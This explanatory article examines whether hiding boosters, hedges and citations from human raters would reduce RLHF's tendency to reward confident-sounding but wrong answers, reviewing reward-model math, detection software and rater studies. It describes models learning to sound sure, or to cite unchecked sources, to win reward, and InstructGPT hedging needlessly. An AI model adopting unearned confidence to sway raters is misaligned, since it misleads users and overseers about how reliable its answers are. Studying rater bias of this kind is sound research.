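# Hiding confidence markers, hedges and citations from human raters

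## How ratings train a model, and what a rater sees

Masking means hiding signs of confidence or backing in an AI answer so that they don't influence a rater's verdict on whether the answer is correct. These signs include words such as "definitely" and "I think", appeals to unnamed experts, and lists of references. Companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, pay people to judge the models' answers and then train the models on those judgments. If a confident tone or a list of references wins an answer more approval than its content deserves, training passes that preference on to the model. One proposed remedy is an interface that masks these signs during rating.

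A rater might compare two answers to the question of when the first human-to-human heart transplant took place. Answer A gives the year as "definitely" 1968 and includes three references. Answer B reads "I think it was 1967, though I'm not certain". B is right, because Christiaan Barnard performed the operation in Cape Town on 3 December 1967. A rater who remembers only that it happened in the late 1960s has to look the date up or go by something else in the answers.

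### From a rater's choice to a trained model

A rater is a person who scores model answers or chooses between them to help train or evaluate the model. The best-known way to train on those choices is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three-step version that became standard, which OpenAI used to build its InstructGPT model.

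1. Contractors write good answers to a set of prompts, about 13,000 in this case, and the developers train a language model to imitate them.
2. The model produces several answers to the same prompt and a contractor ranks them. InstructGPT's contractors ranked between four and nine at a time, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. On these pairs the developers train a reward model, a second model that predicts raters' judgments. It takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number.
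3. The answering model writes answers to further prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the answering model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

In the third step, the reward model replaces the raters, and it can score far more answers than they could read.

For the second step, let *d* be the reward model's score for Answer A minus its score for Answer B. The predicted probability that a rater picks A is then 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Suppose that ten raters see the transplant pair and seven pick A. The best fit is a lead for A of about 0.85 points, so the wrong answer now has the higher reward. The formula does not include whether either answer is true. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning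 from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer in such data need not be correct, since the rater has only found it better than the alternative.

Real reward models seldom get ten votes on one pair. To save money, most of the InstructGPT comparisons were labelled by only one contractor each, and contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. A reward model therefore has to learn from patterns that recur across thousands of noisy choices. A confident tone can recur in this way because it can appear in an answer to almost any question, while the date of a particular operation hardly ever comes up again.

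If the reward model's score were simply *c* points for a correct date plus *s* points for sounding sure, Answer B would earn *c* and Answer A would earn *s*, so A would score higher whenever *s* is larger than *c*. The best answer, "definitely 1967", would earn both. The answering model can earn *s* every time but *c* only when it has the date right, so on questions where it has no reliable answer, sounding sure is the only part of the reward still available. Real reward models do not split their scores so neatly, but the incentive is similar. Anything that consistently makes raters favor an answer earns reward, whether or not it has to do with being right.

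In the third step, developers limit how far the model can drift in pursuit of reward. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward, and the penalty grew as the answering model's word choices moved further from those of the model trained in the first step. The penalty does not separate reward gained through better facts from reward gained through a better tone, because both count toward the same score.

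Ratings may also teach a model to hedge too much. InstructGPT sometimes hedged on questions with a plain answer. Asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspected, but did not test, that this happened partly because they had told labelers to reward "epistemic humility". Labelers may have favoured answers that hedged, and the reward model may have learned that preference.

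Some developers use a shorter process. They may leave the answering model unchanged, have it write many answers to each question, and keep the one with the highest reward. Or they may use direct preference optimization, which trains the answering model directly on the raters' pairs, without a separate reward model. In both cases, the raters' choices still determine which kind of answer is favored.

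Human ratings also play a smaller part in training than they did in 2022. In the September 2026 edition of his book, Lambert describes RLHF as one part of a longer process that also includes training on problems whose answers a program can check. AI models now supply many of the preference judgments that people used to make. He reports that the leading laboratories still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage, and that outsiders do not know how they balance human and AI data.

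### What raters have in front of them

What a rater can notice depends on the screen and the instructions, which differ a good deal between published projects. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), an early Anthropic project, crowdworkers talked with a model and, at each of its turns, chose the more helpful and honest of two replies. The researchers told them that "lying isn't helpful", but otherwise let them rely largely on their own intuition. The researchers did not expect much fact-checking, and they noted that crowdworkers often preferred replies containing web links that did not work.

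A rater in that position who was given the transplant pair would see one answer with "definitely" and three references, another with "I'm not certain", and a scale for rating which is better. Opening the references would take extra time, and nobody had asked the rater to do it.

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, asked for much more. Their model searched the web before it answered and quoted passages from the pages it found, and raters saw those passages next to the answer. The full procedure ran as follows:

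- read the question, and flag it if it made no sense;
- read the first answer and its references, and rate how trustworthy the references were;
- mark each claim in the answer for how well it was supported and how relevant it was;
- do the same for the second answer;
- compare the two on several separate points, such as unsupported information and coherence;
- give one final rating of overall usefulness on a five-point scale.

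A comparison took about ten minutes on average. Raters judged whether a claim was supported by a reliable reference or was common knowledge, and did not have to research the facts themselves. Nakano and colleagues considered this easier and less subjective than judging whether the claim was true. For most of the project, raters could skip everything except the final rating in nine out of ten comparisons. Only the final rating was used in training, so the model was not trained on the raters' detailed judgments about which claims had support.

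References were essential to this design. Its makers saw that a model rewarded for convincing raters has an incentive to pick references that raters will find convincing, even where those references do not fairly represent the evidence.

Nakano and colleagues also compared the model's answers with popular answers from the online forum Reddit. Reddit answers rarely cite anything, so a list of sources would have shown raters which answer came from the model. The team therefore removed all citations and references from the model's answers. They also hired new contractors and told them to use a search engine to check any claim that was not obvious to them, and not to click on links in the answers. This amounted to masking, but in an evaluation rather than in training data. The evaluation cannot isolate the effect of masking, because the competing answers, the contractors and the instructions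 changed along with the references.

These accounts are direct evidence of what raters of model answers saw on their screens, but they don't establish how much the display alone affects ratings. Ouyang and colleagues called in 2022 for more study of how interface design affects the data labelers produce, and Lambert still describes the subject as not well studied.

### The vocabulary of cues

A *confidence marker* is anything in an answer that shows how sure the speaker is. Confidence markers include *hedges*, which are words that signal doubt about a claim (such as B's "I think"), *boosters*, which are words that signal certainty (such as A's "definitely"), and stated probabilities (such as "80% sure").

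An *authority cue* is a sign of expertise or backing that is not itself checkable evidence. "Medical historians agree that it was 1968" contains one, because it names no historian whose work a reader could look up. A *citation* is a pointer to a specific source given to support a claim, such as the headline and date of a newspaper report on the operation. The three references under Answer A are citations. The cited source may support the claim, contradict it or do neither, and a rater can find out which only by following the citation. Until then, the citation affects the rater much as an authority cue does.

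The *content judgment* is the rater's judgment of whether the claims in an answer are correct, regardless of how the answer presents them. For the transplant pair, the right content judgment is that A's year is wrong and B's is right. Most interfaces collect a broader judgment than this. A rater may know that the year was 1967 and still choose A as the more useful answer, perhaps because it includes further reading. The overall score will not show this, because a single score obscures the reasons behind it, as Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) observe in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*.

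*Calibration* is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often its claims are correct. If a model says it is "70% sure" of each of a hundred different dates and about seventy are right, it is well calibrated at that level. B was correct, but one correct answer isn't enough to judge whether "I'm not certain" expressed the proper amount of doubt. We would need many answers in which the model used the same words.

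### The transplant pair with the cues hidden

Here is the pair as a rater would see it in an ordinary interface, and again with the confidence markers and references taken out.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Without masking | "It was definitely 1968", followed by three references | "I think it was 1967, though I'm not certain" |
| With masking | "It was 1968" | "It was 1967" |

The simplest way to hide these cues from raters is to delete them. Other designs show every cue in the same form, or restore the cues after the rater has recorded a judgment of the content.

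The unmasked answers differ in the year, the tone and the presence of references, and a rater could vote for A because of any of these. The masked answers differ only in the year. Raters who know the date will choose B. The others can no longer choose A for its tone or references, so they must look up the date, guess, or call it a tie if the interface allows one.

That same rater has also lost useful information. A's references might have been the quickest way to check the date, and one of them might have exposed the mistake by giving the year as 1967. B's hedge was a fair warning to verify the answer before relying on it. In another pair, the confident, well-referenced answer may be the correct one.

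The case for masking therefore depends on whether it stops raters from approving confident errors such as Answer A, and whether it also removes information they should be using. A masked interface could make raters less likely to approve A but also worse at recognising when an answer's confidence is justified.

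## Telling a confidence marker or citation from the claim it accompanies

The masked version of the transplant pair changed "I think it was 1967, though I'm not certain" to "It was 1967", which kept the year the same. The same kind of edit would change "There is a 60% chance of rain" to "It will rain", which is a different forecast. Designers of a masked interface therefore need a way to tell words that express the speaker's doubt from words that belong to the claim. The evidence on how to do this is indirect, because it comes from linguistics and from software that analyses scientific articles, encyclopedia entries and model outputs rather than from tests on raters.

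### The deletion test

Some phrases, such as "I think" and "I believe", weaken the speaker's commitment to a claim. Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, use the linguists' term "plausibility shields" for these. Other words, such as "about" and "approximately", loosen the claim itself and are called "approximators". A speaker who says the transplant happened in "about 1967" makes a looser claim than one who says "I think it was 1967", but may be completely sure that it is true.

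In most cases, words are content if deleting them changes what would make the sentence false, and a confidence marker if it doesn't. Masking can remove markers but should leave content. Suppose the operation took place in 1968. "It was 1967" and "I think it was 1967" would both be wrong, even though the second speaker expressed doubt. "It was about 1967" would still be acceptable. So "I think" is a marker and "about" is content.

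Words for frequency are part of the claim too. Deleting "sometimes" from "Swans are sometimes black" makes a true sentence false. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026), which scores the written reasoning of language models, counts "sometimes", "often" and "approximately" as uncertainty markers, along with "I think" and "probably". Such a list may be good enough for measuring how cautious a text sounds, but an interface that deleted everything on it would make some correct answers wrong.

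The test should count only falsehoods about the subject of the user's question, which here is an operation. Without this restriction, "I think it was 1967" could count as true whatever the year was, because taken literally it reports only a thought.

"Perhaps" and "might" are harder to separate from the claim. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Modality* sets out the standard view, that a sentence with "maybe" or "perhaps" attributes possibility to something. On that view, "Perhaps it was 1967" claims very little, and learning that the year was 1968 hardly refutes it. *Epistemic Modality and Coordination under Uncertainty* (2021) likewise argues that "It might be raining" is not a statement about the speaker's confidence, although listeners infer low confidence from the choice of words.

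*The Human and the Mechanical* (2024) places claims on a scale of commitment. A plain claim conveys full commitment, a claim with "must" partial commitment, and a claim with "might" only trivial commitment. Deleting "might" therefore moves a claim from the bottom of the scale to the top. Raters who don't know that the interface has removed a hedge will read "It was 1967" as something the model asserted outright.

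### Seven hard cases

| Wording | After deletion | Can it be masked? |
|---|---|---|
| "The treaty was probably signed in 1648" | "The treaty was signed in 1648" | Usually, but the test gives no clear verdict |
| "There is a 60% chance of rain" | "It will rain" | No |
| "Ibuprofen may cause stomach bleeding" | "Ibuprofen causes stomach bleeding" | Not safely, because "may" has several meanings |
| "According to the WHO, adults need at least 150 minutes of moderate exercise a week" | "Adults need at least 150 minutes of moderate exercise a week" | Only if the question was about exercise and not about the WHO |
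| "Studies show that ibuprofen relieves headaches" | "Ibuprofen relieves headaches" | Yes, unless the question was about the research |
| "I don't know" | Nothing | No |
| Three references, in reply to a request for three references | Nothing | No |

Suppose an answer says that a treaty was "probably" signed in 1648, but it was signed in 1649. Most readers would say that the answer had the year wrong, which makes "probably" a confidence marker rather than part of the claim. But a historian working from damaged records might mean that the surviving evidence favours 1648, which could be true even if the treaty was signed a year later. Rett, in *On Modal Subjectivity*, describes the same ambiguity in words of this kind, between a reading tied to the speaker and one that reflects general knowledge. The linguist Anna Papafragou holds that such words don't affect whether the sentence is true when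 they are tied to the speaker, and Rett argues against her.

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) treats "probably" as part of a claim's content, an operator with its own rules of inference. If two independent claims are each 60% likely, each is probably true, but the chance that both are true is only 36%. A reader who sees both claims without "probably" may combine them into a conclusion that is more likely wrong than right. Masking "probably" is still reasonable when a question has one recorded answer, such as a date, and the rater judges only that answer, but the word should stay in an answer about how strong the evidence is.

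A dry day makes the forecast "It will rain" false but doesn't refute a forecast of a 60% chance of rain. To check the 60% forecast, a rater would have to compare it with the one the weather service published, or look at how often it rained after many such forecasts. But in "I'm 60% sure that it rained in Cape Town yesterday", the percentage describes only the speaker's confidence, because yesterday was either wet or dry. An interface can therefore mask it. This means software can't classify a probability just by finding a percentage sign. The word "likely" is no easier to classify, since *Probabilistic modeling of rational communication with conditionals* (2021) reports findings that it can express either an objective chance or the speaker's own uncertainty.

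"Ibuprofen may cause stomach bleeding" could mean that the drug causes bleeding in some people, which is the usual meaning on a medicine leaflet, or that researchers don't yet know whether it causes bleeding. Without "may", the sentence can sound as if everyone who takes the drug bleeds, so a rater might mark a correct warning as an exaggeration. "Ibuprofen causes stomach bleeding in some people" would avoid this, but only an editor who knows which meaning was intended can write it. "May" can also give permission, as in "You may take ibuprofen with food". Words about what someone is allowed or required to do are always part of the claim. *SAGE (Subjectivity-Aware Generation Estimator)* (2026), a framework for detecting AI-written reviews, calls these words *deontic* and separates them from *epistemic* words, which concern what is likely given the evidence.

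The sentence about exercise makes one claim about what the World Health Organization (WHO) recommends and another about how much exercise adults need. Either could be false while the other is true. The WHO's name has to stay if the user asked what it recommends, because the name is then part of the answer. If the user asked how much exercise adults need, the name only supports the figure, and an interface can hide it while the rater judges the figure. A program can't apply this test unless it sees the question as well as the answer. Even when the name can be hidden, someone should check later that the WHO did say this, because a false attribution is itself an error.

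**Unnamed studies.** Deleting "Studies show that" from "Studies show that ibuprofen relieves headaches" removes the claim that such studies exist. But hiding it loses little, because the phrase mainly adds authority and names no study a rater could look up. "One study in mice suggests" is more informative because it shows how limited the evidence is. Deleting it could turn a careful report of a single experiment into a general medical claim.

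If a model's whole answer is "I don't know", deleting those words leaves no claim to judge. The rater can only decide whether the model should have tried to answer, so an interface needs a separate category for such replies. "I don't know the exact year, but it was in the late 1960s" does contain a claim, and its first half can be deleted. "Nobody knows" is a claim about human knowledge, though it may sound like a hedge, and it can be wrong. InstructGPT, for example, wrongly replied that nobody could accurately predict what a cannonball would do to a pumpkin. Masking that reply as a hedge would have hidden the mistake from raters.

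**References on request.** When a user asks for three references on the first heart transplant, the citations are the answer. The rater has to check whether the sources exist and deal with the operation, and can't do that if the interface hides the citations.

### The two functions of a citation

A citation points to evidence that a reader can check, but it also makes an answer look credible to a reader who checks nothing. The evidence is useful only if the rater follows the citation or reads a quoted passage from the source. A broken link leads to no evidence but still looks like a reference, and the crowdworkers in Anthropic's early project often preferred replies that contained such links.

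Zhou and colleagues also distinguish phrases that name a source, such as "Wikipedia says", from phrases that leave it vague, such as "They said". Only a named source gives the reader somewhere to look, but named sources differ in how easy they are to check. A rater who sees "According to the WHO" has to search a large organization's publications, while a rater given a document title and page number can go straight to the passage. A well-known name may impress a reader equally with or without those details.

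Most citations are separate from the claims they follow, by the deletion test. The first human-to-human heart transplant took place in 1967 whether or not an answer cites a newspaper report on it. An interface can therefore hide the citation from a rater who is judging whether the year is right, but not from one who is judging whether the source supports the claim, because that rater has to compare the two. WebGPT's raters had to judge support, so they needed to see the passages that the model had quoted.

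Masking a citation can also hide an error. An answer might give the right year but cite an article that doesn't exist. Raters would be right to mark the year correct, but the answer would still mislead anyone who relied on the reference. If a developer wants to penalize invented sources, raters have to check the citations as a separate task.

### How software finds the markers

The simplest way for software to find the markers it needs to hide is a word list. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) used one to measure how confident models sounded when they explained moral verdicts. Its hedges include "might", "perhaps", "probably" and all forms of "seem" and "appear". Its boosters include "clearly", "definitely" and "certainly". The score is the number of boosters minus the number of hedges, per 100 words. To handle negation, the program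 ignores any marker that has "not", "never" or a similar word among the three words before it, so "not clearly" does not count as confidence. This rule would miss the negation in "I would not say it was definitely 1968", where "not" comes four words before "definitely".

Their checks turned up both kinds of error that a list can make:

- A false positive is a word that the program flags although it isn't a marker. "Reasonable" had looked like a candidate for the hedge list, but "Your reaction is reasonable" is a firm moral judgment. The researchers read 200 sampled uses of "reasonable", "understandable" and "valid", found no true hedges, and left all three words out.
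- A miss is a marker that the program overlooks. The list catches "I'm not entirely sure, but..." only in part, because the doubt lies in the whole phrase and not in any one word.

In the transplant pair, this list would match "definitely" in Answer A but nothing in Answer B, because it contains neither "I think" nor "not certain". A masking program built on it would show raters "It was 1968" against "I think it was 1967, though I'm not certain". The wrong answer would still sound surer, and the rater might believe that the interface had dealt with tone. The list was never meant for masking, and a longer one would do better on this pair, but longer lists also catch more content. *Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation* (Parfenova, Denzler and Pfeffer, 2025) used lists of 65 expressions of certainty and 70 of hedging. The certainty list includes "always", though a single exception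 makes a claim with "always" false. It also includes "must", though *The Human and the Mechanical* ranks "must" as expressing less commitment than a plain claim.

These word lists were built for measurement, where occasional errors may matter little when averaged over thousands of texts. A masking program edits the answer a rater is about to judge, so each false positive can change a claim.

The best-known public test of such software predates today's language models. In *The CoNLL-2010 Shared Task*, Farkas, Vincze and colleagues (2010) gave 23 teams texts in which linguists had marked expressions of uncertainty by hand. One set came from biology papers and the other from Wikipedia, where the linguists marked "weasel words" such as "Experts say" and "Some people think", which create an impression of substance without giving a source. The table gives the best system's results on each task.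 *Precision* is the share of flagged items that were correct, *recall* is the share of true items that the system found, and the *F-score* combines the two.

| What the system had to find | Precision | Recall | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain sentences in biology papers | 85.0% | 87.7% | 86.4 |
| Uncertain sentences in Wikipedia | 72.0% | 51.7% | 60.2 |
| The exact hedging words in biology papers | 81.7% | 81.0% | 81.3 |
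| The exact weasel words in Wikipedia | 63.0% | 25.7% | 36.5 |
| Hedging words in biology papers, plus the stretch of text they affect | 59.6% | 55.2% | 57.3 |

The results for exact words matter most for masking, since an interface has to hide specific words. In biology papers, the best system missed about one hedge in five. In Wikipedia, it missed about three weasel expressions in four, though only four teams submitted results for that task. A masking interface would treat many weasel words as authority cues, so these old systems were weakest on the cues that lend unearned credibility. Farkas and colleagues also warn that a word on their list may be justified in its context, in which case it isn't a weasel word.

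Even a perfect score would not have made these systems safe for masking. The linguists counted "or" as a hedge in the biology papers, but in "The operation took place in 1967 or 1968" it is part of the claim. In the medical example "Mild bladder wall thickening raises the question of cystitis", the hedge is "raises the question of", and deleting it leaves no grammatical sentence. The doubt also applies only to the cystitis, since the thickening was observed. A program has to identify which words a hedge applies to before it can rewrite the sentence without it.

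Language models can now extract confidence markers. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) split model answers into sentences and asked Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, to pull out the markers and put them in a standard form. On 300 hand-annotated samples, its precision was 0.97 and its recall was 1.0, so it missed none of the markers the researchers had found.

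That is far better than the 2010 results, but the task was easier. Liu and Cohan told the answering models to be brief and to use at most one marker per sentence, and they discarded sentences with more than one. In an ordinary answer such as "I think it was probably around 1967", a masking program should remove "I think", and usually "probably", but keep "around". The precision figure measures agreement with human annotators on what sounds uncertain, not how often deleting the extracted words would change a claim, so it doesn't show whether a model can do this. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) notes that hedge detection depends heavily on the domain, so designers would have to measure errors on the kind of answers their raters see.

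A language model could also rewrite the answer once it has found the markers. The closest check on such rewriting comes from van Nuenen and Sachdeva, who had Gemini 2.5 Flash change how personal dilemmas were presented without changing the conflict itself, for example by switching from first to third person or adding an expression of self-doubt. Two reviewers read 100 of the altered texts and agreed that all of them preserved the core conflict. However, one reviewer noticed unintended changes in 19 texts and the other in 8, and their rate of agreement implies that only one text was on both lists. Removing a hedge is a smaller edit than most of these, but if careful readers disagree about whether a rewrite has changed anything else, one person's approval is weak evidence that a masked answer still makes the original claim.

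## How expressed certainty changes what raters accept

Masking takes careful editing and can damage a claim, so it is worth attempting only if raters give expressed certainty too much weight. Some weight is reasonable. For *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested nine models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic in 2023 on 284 multiple-choice questions, mostly with instructions to express how sure they were. Answers with a booster were right 53% of the time and answers with a hedge 32%, compared with 25% for guessing. A rater would therefore have had some reason to trust the confident answers more, although nearly half of them were wrong. The case for masking needs evidence that a confident tone makes raters overlook errors, not just that they like it.

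### Assertive answers and missed errors

Hosking and colleagues looked for that evidence among raters of model answers, though their experiment did not involve masking. They had five models from 2023 summarize news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. In one version, they told the models to respond in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way", as if they did not know the topic. In another, they told them to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", as if they knew the topic well. A baseline had no instruction about tone, and in two others they asked for simple and complex language respectively. Raters saw the answers but not the instructions.

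Three separate groups of crowdworkers judged the answers. The first scored overall quality from 1 to 5, the second marked whether each answer contained each of seven kinds of error, and the third scored how assertive and how complex the answers were. The experiment covered 1,500 answers and produced 7,200 annotations, including quality checks.

Telling a model to sound sure might also change how many mistakes it makes. To allow for this, the researchers labelled 300 answers for each kind of error themselves and used those labels to estimate the true error rate. The table shows how many answers the raters and the researchers each marked as factually wrong, excluding refusals.

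| Hidden instruction | Marked wrong by crowdworkers | Marked wrong by the researchers | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | −5.4 |
| None (baseline) | 4.3% | 20.3% | −16.1 |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | −22.3 |

If every answer the crowdworkers marked as wrong really was wrong, they caught more than half of the faulty cautious answers, about a fifth of the faulty baseline answers and one in eleven of the faulty assertive ones. The pattern was the same for answers that misstated something in the user's request, where the gaps were 6.0 points for cautious answers, 10.3 for baseline and 16.7 for assertive.

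The crowdworkers were instructed to check facts with Wikipedia or Google. But they earned 60 pence for each pair of answers, and their median pay was over £13 an hour, which implies that a typical pair took less than three minutes. That is little time to check two answers for seven kinds of error, and far less than the roughly ten minutes WebGPT's raters took.

Another result suggests how tone could affect judgments about facts. In an earlier part of the study, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters an answer that the model had written for a different request. Raters marked these irrelevant answers as factually wrong more often, even though their facts were no worse. The researchers suspect that raters form an early impression of an answer, which then affects how they judge each specific point. If so, asking raters to judge content separately from the overall score isn't enough to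 keep that impression out of the content judgment.

Overall quality scores also correlated with assertiveness (0.68) and complexity (0.53). Neither correlation establishes the direction of influence, because a better answer may also seem more assertive. The wording of the form makes this more likely. Crowdworkers were asked "How assertive and persuasive is the response?", so they could give a good answer a high assertiveness score simply because it was convincing.

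Factual errors, by contrast, had little effect on quality scores. In a separate set of 900 outputs, refusing to answer lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. A developer who trains on such scores therefore rewards a property that correlates with assertiveness but only weakly with accuracy. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B, a Meta model trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of quality, which may be a result of this kind of training. They call this finding preliminary because the models differed in other ways too.

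### How much of the gap comes from tone

The hidden instructions changed the refusal rate as well as the tone. Refusals rose from 3.5% of answers in the baseline to 24% with the cautious instruction. The researchers report that counting refusals does not change their conclusions much. But if refusals are left out, the remaining cautious answers cover only requests the models attempted, and those requests may have been easier.

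The cautious answers also tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong. In one published example, the question was how to make sloe gin. Cohere's Command 52B model normally gave a recipe. With the cautious instruction, it replied that it didn't know much about sloe gin and explained how to make ordinary gin instead. With the assertive instruction, it gave a different recipe, in which the cook boils the berries with sugar and water. Because these answers differ in content, no masking program could turn one into another by deleting hedges and boosters.

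The reference labels are a further weakness, because the researchers knew what they expected to find and concede that their labels are not strictly unbiased. The sample is also small, with 300 answers split across five conditions, or 60 each. With refusals removed, the percentages in the table match 6 errors in 48 cautious answers, 12 in 59 baseline answers and 14 in 57 assertive ones. Two fewer errors in the assertive condition would almost close the gap with the baseline, so it is unclear whether the assertive answers really contained more mistakes.

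Crowdworkers marked errors in cautious answers three times as often as in assertive ones, and nothing in the researchers' labels suggests that the assertive answers were more accurate. This is good evidence that an assertive style makes raters more likely to miss errors. It is unknown how much of the effect comes from the words that masking would hide, such as "definitely" and "I think".

### A penalty for doubt

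The transplant pair has a booster in one answer and a hedge in the other, and a rater might respond to either. Zhou and colleagues tried to separate the two effects by searching four preference datasets, including the WebGPT comparisons and the data from Anthropic's early project. They expected more boosters in the answers that raters had chosen, but found slightly fewer.

| | Share of chosen answers | Share of rejected answers |
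|---|---|---|
| Contains a booster | 2.72% | 2.95% |
| Contains a hedge | 4.47% | 5.02% |

Raters preferred hedged answers 9% less often than the plain answers they were paired with, and 8% less often than answers with boosters. Plain answers also did slightly better than answers with boosters. Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against doubt but don't particularly favor certainty. The evidence is direct because it comes from real ratings, but the differences are small. The comparison also doesn't control for correctness. Hedged answers may be wrong more often, as they were in the multiple-choice test, so some of the penalty may have been deserved.

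In a companion experiment, the researchers showed 25 people difficult questions about capital cities with only the opening words of an AI reply, such as "I think it's...", and asked whether they would rely on the reply or look up the answer later. People relied on replies with boosters nearly 90% of the time, and on plain openings such as "The answer is" just as often. When the opening contained a hedge, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. Deciding whether to trust an assistant is similar to rating its replies, but not the same task. However, because the answers were hidden, participants had only the wording of the reply to judge.

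If raters behave in the same way, deleting "definitely" from Answer A would change little, because "It was 1968" already sounds certain. Deleting the hedges from Answer B would change a lot, because it would turn a reply people distrust into one they accept. That would help the correct answer in this pair, but it would also help a hedged answer that was wrong.

Software trained on raters' choices can learn the same penalty. Zhou and colleagues gave an open-source reward model from the OpenAssistant project similar questions, again with only the opening phrase of a reply. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, boosters 0.82 and hedges −1.86. By the reward-model formula given earlier, the 2.68-point gap between boosters and hedges corresponds to a 94% chance that a rater would pick the booster. This is only partial evidence about AI judges, since a language model asked to compare two answers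 may respond differently from a reward model.

### Where raters dislike uncertainty and where they don't

Hosking and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues both chose in advance to study confidence. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, instead used a program to find the features that mattered. For each of seven datasets, they trained a small neural network to reduce the difference between two answers to a few recurring features, had a language model describe each feature in words, and estimated how well each one predicted raters' choices between answers of equal length. The table lists the features that concern certainty or doubt.

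| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, votes by users of a public site | Cautious, noncommittal framing | −21% |
| HH-RLHF, from Anthropic's early project | Uncertainty or deflection in place of a direct answer | −14% |
| PRISM, conversations on contested social topics | Uncertainty in place of an answer | −10% |
| PRISM | Definitive opinions in place of uncertainty or neutrality | −8% |
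| Reddit, votes on forum comments | A definitive answer | +8% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset | A definitive answer in place of hedging or refusal | +9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Hedging and tentative language | +3% |
| Community Alignment, conversations about values | Advice that depends on the person's circumstances | +1% |

The change in win rate is the win rate of answers that show the feature more strongly than their rivals, minus the win rate of answers that show it less. A change of −14% means the answer expressing more doubt won about 43 times in 100 and its rival won 57 times.

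The dislike of uncertainty is clearest in Chatbot Arena, HH-RLHF and PRISM. Reddit voters leaned toward definitive answers, but they were voting on comments by other forum users, which is only a comparable setting. The PKU-SafeRLHF results are mixed, with a gain for definitive answers and a small gain for tentative language. Community Alignment shows almost no effect. The method recovered no feature about hedging in the seventh dataset, a mixture assembled for the model Tulu 3.

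PRISM's two results are consistent given the topics its raters discussed, which often included matters such as abortion and religion. The raters marked down replies that expressed uncertainty and gave no answer, as well as replies that took a firm side. On such topics, a firm tone can lower an answer's rating.

Several of these features combine doubt with a failure to answer. Answer B in the transplant pair expresses doubt but still gives a year, whereas "uncertainty in place of an answer" describes a reply that gives no answer, which raters may have good reason to reject. The figures therefore don't measure how much adding "I think" would hurt an otherwise identical answer with raters.

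Movva and colleagues also tried to filter out questions with objectively correct answers, like the transplant question. Their results therefore show what raters favored on questions that mostly had no objectively correct answer. The results are also correlations, so another property of the answers could explain them. HH-RLHF does not provide a second, independent confirmation of the penalty for doubt, because Zhou and colleagues used data from the same project.

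Training on raters' choices remains risky even if hedges did not cause those choices. Movva and colleagues warn that a model trained on HH-RLHF may learn to avoid all expressions of uncertainty when the raters only wanted a helpful answer. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* (2025), which applies the same method to six datasets, also lists the dislike of uncertainty among preferences that could lead to undesirable behavior.

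### The confidence heuristic

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked college students to evaluate two fictional financial advisors who estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One was reasonably well calibrated, while the other was overconfident and gave more extreme estimates. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident advisor.

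In the second and third experiments, an advisor's confidence influenced how knowledgeable the students thought the advisor was. In the third, it also influenced how many correct judgments they believed the advisor had made. Price and Stone call this the *confidence heuristic*. People who use it assume that a more confident advisor knows more and is right more often. Even a rater who doesn't enjoy a confident tone may pick Answer A when trying to choose the correct year for the heart transplant, because "definitely" seems to be a sign of knowledge.

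Other psychologists object that people do not follow confident speakers blindly. In two experiments, Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007, *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*) found that an error damaged witnesses' credibility more if they had been confident about it. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes a version with two witnesses to a car accident, one confident and one not. People first found the confident witness more credible, but after learning that both had been mistaken about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the unconfident witness more credible.

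MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008) reconcile this with the confidence heuristic. They propose that people treat confidence as a valid sign of accuracy "in the absence of other information", but judge speakers by how well their confidence matches their accuracy once that is visible. Adults seem to do this more readily than children. In *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, adults discredited poorly calibrated informants, while children of five and six did not.

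Some people are wary of high confidence from the start. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that reflective thinkers considered moderately confident advisors more expert than highly confident ones. The difference disappeared when the situation allowed a high degree of certainty. A recorded historical date plausibly allows such certainty, so even a reflective rater might expect an expert to be sure of it. All of this evidence comes from studies of advisors and witnesses, so it applies to raters only by analogy.

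### Raters who never learn the right answer

People in the car accident experiment learned that a confident speaker had been wrong, which a rater may never find out. A rater who scores the transplant pair without learning the year has no reason to trust "definitely" any less in the next pair. The next two answers may also come from different models, so even an error the rater discovers might not count against a particular speaker. MacCoun and colleagues would expect people to rely on confidence under these conditions.

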